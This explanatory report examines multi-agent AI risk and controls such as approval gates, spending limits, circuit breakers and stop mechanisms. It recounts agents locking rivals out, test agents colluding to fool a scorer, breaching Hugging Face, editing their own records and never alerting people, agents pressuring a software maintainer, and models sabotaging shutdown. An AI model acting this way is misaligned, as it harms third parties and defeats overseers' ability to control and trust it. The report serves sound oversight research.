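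Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, meaning all the agents agreed on a way to settle the matter. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or were never resolved. In some other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

A truce between agents doesn't always preserve human oversight. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent had locked the others out before they made peace.

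Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't say how often such conflicts occur. The set-up also made sabotage easy by giving the agents enough access to disable one another's accounts. Separate permissions would have prevented much of the damage, but not the underlying disagreement.

Governance writers worry about similar conflicts with much higher stakes. SIPRI describes a scenario in which one state's agent attacks computer networks and another state's agent defends them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks work better, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking attacks, so each gives the other a reason to escalate. In another SIPRI scenario, agents running a laboratory fail to coordinate on safety rules and accidentally release a dangerous pathogen.

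Neither of these things has happened, and nor have the scenarios that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) sets in electricity grids and social welfare. In one, trading agents destabilise an energy market because they all follow the same trend. In another, welfare agents come to score citizens although nobody designed them to. Such scenarios are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show how likely the outcomes are.

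Some experimental evidence supports the fear of escalation. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents controlled eight countries. All five language models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. SIPRI cites a real-world precedent, the flash crash of 2010, which came from programs reacting to one another, though they were not AI agents.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

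Anderson argues that individually safe agents often do not make a safe group, because a group can lack safety properties that all its members have. Reid and colleagues add that when agents belong to different organisations, they can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls can address.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a version of this claim for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people check its actions and stop it. In the paper's model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The paper illustrates the problem with two countries whose agents both detect a threat to undersea internet cables. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other agent's payoffs mirror them.

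| | The other agent acts | The other agent waits | The other agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other agent is off, an agent gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each agent is corrigible when tested alone. If both wait, each gets 6, the best result available. But an agent that expects the other to act does better by acting too, getting 3 instead of 2. Both agents may then act without approval, and neither can improve its result by changing course alone.

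The example shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Agrawal and colleagues chose the payoffs to illustrate the idea, and even with these payoffs, an agent should wait unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. They also count a group as incorrigible if it has even one stable outcome in which an agent prefers not to wait.

Their more general result is that corrigibility does carry over when the value of two actions taken together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Agents that would wait individually will then also wait as a group, however many there are. Small departures from this condition can change the result. In one example, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough that the risk of a mistaken human decision outweighs the benefit of asking.

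An agent that values its action at 0.4 would therefore wait. But if the other agent is already acting, and the two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so the agent goes ahead without asking. The proof covers agents that choose once, at the same time, with fixed beliefs. Real agents can often communicate, which might help them wait together or collude.

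The experiments give some reason for optimism, because newer models often coordinate better. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, those using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but combined few of them into the shared project. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, largely by staying out of one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents also managed to work in the same files. But the games were bad in every case, even when the agents coordinated better.

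However, greater capability doesn't reliably make a group safer. Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Agents that coordinate well can also coordinate when nobody wants them to, as the sellers did when they agreed on minimum prices and as OpenAI's agents did in their 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

Mixing different models can reduce shared errors, which is useful when agents check one another's work. In some experiments, it also made price collusion among competing sellers harder to sustain. But mixing models is dangerous among cars that share a road. The two driving models failed because they had learned different conventions.

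## Unplanned coordination among agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to communicate, worked together for days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to cooperate or attack anyone. Most evidence of unplanned coordination comes from experiments designed to look for it, but this case happened by accident and affected a real company.

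Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a note about a missing file to an attack

The agents began communicating during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI kept most of them apart and often blocked their internet access, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared internal service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in that service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

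An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 27 June, a security alert during a cybersecurity test led staff to the messages again. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Staff investigated, found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled this incident did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

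The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. On 8 July, agents set up two new message channels a few hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The second became the main channel, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

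The agents soon worked out the secret strings for their tasks without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer. On 9 July, an agent with an unusually large computing budget took over much of the coordination. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the channel while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

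On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it read data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on one. Agents then ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents used the main channel between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the channel as the attack accelerated, over 90% joined it.

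The attack slowed partly by luck. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI stopped the tests only on 19 July, after agents had broken further into its own systems and set off an alert. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

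### Why the agents cooperated

Agents usually found the channel because they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the channel. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the secret string. The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

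Agents with different tasks also had a common interest, since a way to fool the scorer would help them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak recruitment hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Many had several motives, but about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

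OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators' interpretation seems more plausible, because most of the agents already had the right answer. But the two motives are hard to separate, since a record of another agent's attempt might show both a solution and how the scorer had judged it.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the secret string, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

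Self-interest doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. One agent, which still had a very large budget, asked itself whether it would be giving up its own chance, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it that the result "saves hundreds". But many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the answer, so they had less to lose than it seems.

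This readiness to help probably came partly from training. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed old training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels and training had reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases, such as agents passing one another data they were not meant to share, rose sharply during one run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally trained its agents to create something like the July channel. This explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests it.

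The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A second had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

The agents had in effect built their own approval gates, with other agents giving approval instead of people. These gates sometimes restrained them. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another refused because the email would be manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered.

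Some agents refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to report.

### How much speed, accumulation and interaction contributed

In terms of the response-time inequality, OpenAI had enough time to prevent the attack, so speed does not explain its failure. Its staff had seen warning signs about six weeks, two weeks and six days beforehand, and even the new main channel had been running for more than two days when an agent first read data from a Hugging Face server. But OpenAI was slow to detect that channel and had not understood the old one. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, but the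 dates make it believable.

Speed mattered more for Hugging Face. Agents posted its credentials on their channel 26 minutes after first reading data from its server. Once they could run commands, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face locked them out two to three days after the first breach. At a tenth of the speed, the agents would have made only four to seven hours' worth of progress by then, too little to run their first command, which took them more than 11 hours. Hugging Face might have lost some data but kept control of its servers. This assumes that it would have noticed a slower attack just as soon, which is uncertain because a slower attack would have been less conspicuous.

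No human could have read all the messages, which numbered more than 70,000 in five days, or almost ten a minute. Someone only needed to see one to discover the channel, but the volume became an obstacle when people tried to understand what had happened. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI models to read the records, and those models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check.

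Accumulation in the strict sense, where no single step is objectionable, played a small part. A reviewer might well have ignored the first note about a missing file, but any reviewer would have objected to an agent using strangers' credentials or reading a company's private data, even without knowing what came before.

In a looser sense, the agents drifted step by step, from asking for files to sharing ways around restrictions to attacking another company. One wrote that they had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI also found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the channel. Different staff members dealt with the signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and apparently nobody put them together. A payment limit that ignores earlier payments has a similar weakness.

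Interaction among the agents seems to have contributed most. One agent found the credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, another found a way to run commands there, and hundreds more took part. About 20% of the agents on the channel were taking part in the attack before one showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's server, and the share then quickly rose to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

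The group may not explain all of the misbehavior. In May, an agent that could not find a file had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it, apparently without help. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to discover the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes agents more inclined to misbehave than most. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the channel were only 6% of them.

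Neither account describes what the same agents did when they had no way to communicate, so it is unclear how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Many were already trying to cheat, so the incident is not a case of individually safe agents forming an unsafe group. Most likely, the channel turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint attack by giving agents abilities they lacked and a reason to ignore their doubts.

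### Weak safeguards and a short investigation

OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It says its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations". It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. Anderson notes that the models were also less likely than usual to refuse such requests. Ordinary security monitoring was still running, and it produced the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

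The incident is therefore strong evidence of what capable agents can do under weak safeguards, but it gives little indication of how often customers' agents would do the same. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. The number of agents running also matters, because one agent was enough to find the credentials and a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven.

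The outside investigators had six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues' figures for the size of the group are fairly reliable. By their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and could link 99 of them to an agent in the set.

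The investigators' account of the agents' motives is less certain. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to carefully check how it classified the 100 agents' motives. By their count, agents had also altered small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

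The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI responded. The evidence on what staff noticed and when therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its response. Still, OpenAI disclosed that staff saw the messages on two occasions before the July crash, which hardly flatters the company.

### Agents that left accounts for later agents

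The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case on 28 July, also during cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

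Anderson counts this case as unsanctioned coordination, like the OpenAI case, but it is a much weaker example. AISI describes agents using what an earlier agent had left behind, but it does not describe a large group dividing up work or persuading reluctant members to join. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the case is better evidence of how far a single agent will go than of how groups behave.

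The conditions were similarly unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. As with ExploitGym, this may have encouraged agents to break the rules, but some did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

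AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days earlier, and AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the agents as they worked. The alert came from a general security system that detected unusual data leaving the network.

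## Limits, pauses and ways to stop an agent

Because stops often come late, as AISI's did, many of the proposed remedies restrict what an agent can do before anything goes wrong.

### Approval gates for high-stakes actions

An approval gate, where the agent waits for a person's decision, overloads the reviewer if it comes before every action. Designers can instead reserve gates for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends this. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions and medium-risk actions by itself, but an operator is told about the medium-risk ones. It waits for approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible.

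If only 5% of actions need approval, someone reviewing 20 agents that together take 600 actions an hour gets 30 requests an hour and has two minutes for each. The agents can take the other 570 actions without waiting for approval.

A gate works no matter how fast the agent is, because the agent has to wait for approval. It does little to prevent the risks of action bundling, because the scheme classifies each action separately. Reading a customer's file and emailing a supplier might both count as low-risk, even though they could together leak the customer's data. The classification can also be wrong. A developer could easily have put "submit a web form" in the lowest tier, which would have let the false tip reach the Philadelphia police.

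Gates also cause delays, especially when the reviewer is away. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The safe default is usually to refuse, but refusing a request to renew a security certificate that expires at midnight may take the company's website down. How well a gate works also depends on the reviewer. Fewer requests should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

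### Narrow permissions

A developer can rule out an action by not giving the agent the tool or password the action requires. As the law professor Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, the program that carries out a model's requests is ordinary software, so it can block them whatever the model writes.

Narrow permissions are one of the few remedies that prevent harmful combinations of actions before a task starts. If an agent can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, it can't email those records to a supplier. Cutting an agent's tools from 20 to 5 reduces the possible sequences of three different tools from 6,840 to 60, few enough for a designer to check.

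The protection is weaker when several agents work together, since one might read the records and pass them to another that can send email. It also doesn't limit how often an agent uses its permitted tools. The main drawback is that the agent can do less, which tempts users to grant broad permissions to avoid interruptions, as many Claude Code users did.

### Spending limits and the rule for stockbrokers

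A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, and a spending limit caps how much money it can commit. Both can stop a fast agent and keep small amounts from adding up to a large one. The most established precedent is Rule 15c3-5, which covers US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and was at issue in the Knight Capital case.

According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers must check the price and size of orders, individually and over short periods, and reject apparent duplicates. They must also cap the total for each customer and for the firm. If any electronic system helps execute a trade, the checks must be automatic.

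The broker must also keep direct control of the limits, so that customers can't raise them. This matters even more for agents, because some, like Sakana's AI Scientist, try to change their own limits.

Knight's case showed that having a rule doesn't guarantee that the limits work. Mondaq reports that the firm paid $12 million to settle the charges. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists other failures. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, exempted certain types of order, or did not make sure that temporary increases were reversed. Others relied on several separate systems without considering the total, so a customer with a limit of $1 million in each of five systems could reach $5 million.

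FINRA doesn't say how common these failures are, and neither FINRA nor the SEC estimates how many accidents the rule has prevented. The rule is good evidence that a whole industry can run automatic checks at high speed, but weaker evidence of how much harm the checks prevent.

Limits can also block legitimate activity. Brokers therefore use both "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and "soft" blocks, which staff can release after a review. Soft blocks are more flexible, but they have the same problems as approval gates.

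### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured value crosses a set limit. A spending limit might block one payment and let the agent continue with other work, whereas a circuit breaker stops all the activity it covers until someone restarts that activity or a set time passes.

The expense agent files forty claims a minute, so a breaker that trips at ten claims in a minute would stop it after about 15 seconds, with ten payments made instead of eighty. But an agent that files nine wrong claims a minute would never trip the breaker, and would file 540 in an hour. A lower threshold would catch that agent but might also stop normal work on a busy day.

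Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and researchers disagree about whether they calm markets. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but people who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts, since they won't be able to sell during it. If enough people do this, their selling pushes prices towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

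*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker, according to MIT Sloan. In the model, the circuit breaker made prices swing more sharply as they neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. The researchers also report that real market data support the model's predictions.

The US circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But people also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the study concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market. The WFE, a trade group for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which is the opposite of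 a magnet effect. Its members run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in that result.

Evidence from elsewhere is less favourable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 did not stabilise the market and contributed to more volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that also had their own price limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

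These studies cover few halts, all during panics, when it is especially hard to know what would have happened without a halt. The results suggest that a halt can help but that its trigger must be chosen carefully. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues from theory that a trigger based on volatility would produce a weaker magnet effect than one based on the price level.

A magnet effect requires participants that know about the limit and gain by acting before it. One agent paying a company's bills usually has no reason to hurry. Ten agents that share a daily budget might, because each does better by spending early if the money could run out. Giving each agent its own budget would remove the race, but one agent's money could then sit unused while another needs more. Nobody has shown this effect in AI agents, but Anthropic's agents did something similar when they flooded a queue with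 requests to get scarce places.

### Holding actions and undoing them

Delayed execution puts a gap between an agent's instruction and its effect. In the response-time inequality, this increases the time people have to respond, rather than requiring them to react faster. For example, a bank can hold a transfer before sending it, and an email program can keep deleted messages in a bin for 30 days. If OpenClaw had been able to delete emails only in this way, its user would not have had to rush to stop it.

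Delaying an agent's action does little harm when nobody is in a hurry, but it achieves nothing if nobody reviews the action during the wait. Perez recommends that laws require delays only for actions harmful enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. For example, an agent that detects a gas leak shouldn't wait an hour before closing the valve.

Rollback restores a system to an earlier state after someone discovers the harm. It works best for files, code and databases that the company controls. It can't retrieve a message someone has already read, and Perez notes that reversing a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete. Rollback can also destroy good work. For example, restoring a database to its state at 2 p.m. removes everything colleagues have entered since.

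An agent with broad access might delete both records and their backups. Perez therefore recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

### An agent that pays invoices

The controls work best together because each misses failures that another can catch. Suppose a company's agent pays about $15,000 of invoices on a typical day. The company limits each payment to $5,000 and the daily total to $25,000. It also holds every payment for an hour and requires a person to approve the first payment to any new bank account.

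| Failure | $5,000 limit per payment | $25,000 daily total | One-hour hold | Approval for new payees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a $4,800 invoice as $48,000 | Blocks the payment | Would also block it | Not needed | No effect |
| The agent pays the same $900 invoice once a minute | No effect | Blocks the 28th payment | Allows someone to cancel the others | No effect |
| A fraudster sends a $4,000 invoice from a fake supplier | No effect | No effect | Gives someone an hour to notice | A person has to approve it |
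| The agent splits a $12,000 bill into three payments | No effect | No effect | Gives someone an hour to notice | No effect |
| A regular supplier overcharges by $300 every week | No effect | No effect | Gives someone an hour to notice | No effect |

The repeated $900 payment shows how the daily total and the one-hour hold can support each other. On a day with no other payments, the agent reaches $24,300 after 27 payments, and the daily total blocks the next one, 27 minutes after the first. If the block alerts an employee, they have another 33 minutes to cancel everything before the first payment leaves the bank. Without the hold, the company would already have lost $23,400 on duplicates when the alert arrived. The hold alone would only have delayed each payment by an hour, because nobody would have received an alert.

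The fake supplier gets approved if the person reviewing new payees doesn't check the invoice properly. The approval requirement also has to apply to new bank accounts rather than new names, because a fraudster may pose as an existing supplier whose account details have changed.

None of the automatic checks catches the split bill or the weekly overcharge. The overcharge costs $15,600 a year, but the payments are small, spread out and made to a known supplier. Someone has to compare the invoices with what the company ordered to find it. The daily total also has to cover every copy of the agent, since two copies with separate totals could spend $50,000 a day.

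The controls cause problems even when the agent works perfectly. A person has to handle a genuine $7,000 invoice, urgent payments arrive an hour late, and the company may reach its daily limit at the end of the month. Staff might then raise the limit and forget to lower it again, as some brokers did.

### A limit on unsupervised steps

None of the four controls on the invoice agent limits how long it can work before a person checks on it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators set such a limit. Osogami is concerned with the most extreme risks, including human extinction, where learning from a mistake may be impossible.

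Osogami assumes that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and that a short sequence of the remaining actions is probably safe. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal are safe together. Osogami counts actions because they are easy to record, whereas nobody can observe everything in the world that might make an action dangerous.

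He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In its simplest form, his condition is:

*If all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then sequences of T actions are acceptable.*

The first part has to hold for every normal situation the agent might start in. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to nine actions are very safe, an agent may take ten before a person has to step in. Allowing eleven actions would require evidence that sequences of ten are also very safe, not just safe enough to allow. The stricter standard leaves a margin for the risk added by one more step.

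The word "all" makes this condition very hard to meet. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each step has 512 billion possible sequences of nine steps, without counting the different messages it could send or files it could open. Tests can cover only a tiny share of these, so a regulator would have to assume that the untested sequences resemble the tested ones.

More generally, Osogami would allow a sequence that is sufficiently similar to one known to be very safe. But a small difference can make a sequence unsafe. An agent might spend nine steps preparing a confidential report and then email it either to the manager who asked for it or to a competitor. The two sequences have the same length and differ only in one address. Designing a measure that separates them would require knowing why the address matters, which is much of what regulators were trying to find out. Osogami mentions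 more detailed ways to compare sequences but favours length because regulators could apply it widely.

Someone also has to define a step. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as using another program, and ignoring its internal reasoning. Even then, one step could run a script that deletes 10,000 files. Developers would propose their own definitions for a regulator to review, so they might be tempted to pack more into each step.

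Osogami would count the connected actions of several agents together, but he acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance. OpenAI's agents collaborated this way in July 2026, when they discovered one another's messages.

With a limit of ten steps, a 200-step task would need 19 pauses, but these would reduce its total risk only if people found errors during them. The limit would also make agents slower and less useful. Osogami accepts this and says he intends to slow the growth of their autonomy. His proposal seems more useful for scheduling reviews than for proving that an agent is safe.

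### Why a stop may fail

If the other controls don't prevent harm, someone has to stop the agent. People often call the way to do this a "kill switch", a term Perez considers misleading because an agent has no single place where a switch would stop everything.

He identifies at least six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computer chips and the power supply. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but other software may still carry out the old ones. The program may try another tool if one is cut off, and it can start again elsewhere if its server is shut down. Different companies often control these places, and perhaps none of them can stop the whole system.

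An agent is harder to stop when several copies of it are running, because stopping one leaves the others active. Cancelling a password that all the copies use may be faster than finding each one, although it also cuts off any other program that relies on the password. The owner of a system under attack can sometimes lock the agents out without finding them. Hugging Face did this to OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were.

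A stop can also come too late. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells a person's investments faster than they can read the confirmations. For the invoice agent, the hold prevents this only if the stop command also cancels the waiting payments. Otherwise, those payments could still leave the bank for up to an hour after the agent shuts down.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be dangerous. Suppose a company's agent stops after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it may pay again. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects the duplicate. An interruption is harder to handle when the agent is moving customer records between databases, because some records may then exist in both databases and others in neither.

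Older industries have learned to plan for this. Operators shut down chemical plants in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, they let planes already in the air land. The 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec happened partly because a stopped train was not properly secured. Firefighters responding to a fire on the parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes lost pressure, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

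An agent might also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments designed to test for resistance, in which some of the 13 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. A benchmark with more realistic scenarios found a rate of about 16%. But agents can be too willing to stop. In one case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to delete its files, shut itself down and transfer its administrator privileges. A stop mechanism should therefore work without the agent's cooperation and check who is giving the order.

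Perez also studied how often people or automatic systems stop harmful AI. In 972 of 1,213 reported incidents, or about 80%, neither did so while the harm was taking place. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic cut-off inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, a way to stop the AI was available but nobody used it.

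The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail, because the incidents come from a database of things that went wrong, where a stop that prevented harm would rarely appear. Two AI models classified the incidents, and they agreed only 60% of the time about whether a stop had been feasible. The study also provides little evidence about software agents. Of the 30 cases Perez found in which an autonomous system lacked the technology for a stop, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents.

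Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven had binding requirements for some kind of stop. Only three of those covered stopping a system in operation, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart. He proposes that every company controlling part of an agent be required to maintain a way to stop that part, and that the companies agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use.

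Broad powers to stop AI systems would also have drawbacks. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July.

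## Records, agent identities and system-level monitoring

When the invoice agent splits a $12,000 bill into three payments, the automatic checks miss the split because none of them compares the payments with the bill. An overseer could catch it with a record that links all three payments to the invoice. If three agents made one payment each, the overseer would also need to know that the agents were working on the same job.

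### Who acted, and for whom

An agent identifier is a label that stays with one agent for as long as it runs. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent, linked to a named person responsible for that copy.

Suppose a company runs five copies of its invoice agent through one shared bank login. If one copy pays a fraudster, the bank's records show only the login, so the company can't tell which copy made the payment, who gave it the task or what else it paid. It may have to suspend all five. Companies can already avoid this by registering agents in the systems that manage employees' access.

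Reid and colleagues suggest that action records include each agent's actions, the messages between agents, intermediate results and the information each agent had at the time. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message, since that can show where a false belief began.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, one of these agents, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it.

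A label showing who created the file and from what source would have made the mistake easy to spot. But it might not have stopped the search, because the agents carried on even after people repeatedly told them there was no list. Records mainly help someone who has the authority to step in.

Even with a complete record, investigators may be unable to identify a culprit. The decisive step can be hard to find among thousands of others. There may also be no single decisive step, as when many agents each make a few too many requests and together overload a shared system. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of the system.

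### Structured handoffs

When one agent passes work to another in prose, the second agent may guess at anything the first left out. A structured handoff replaces the prose with a form, so that software can check each field before the work continues.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel. The chatbot passes the request on accurately to a booking agent, but the message omits the contractor's location and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent the request as a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

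Such misunderstandings are common. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. The study doesn't show how many of those failures a form would have prevented. A form can ensure that someone has entered a departure airport, but not that it's the right one.

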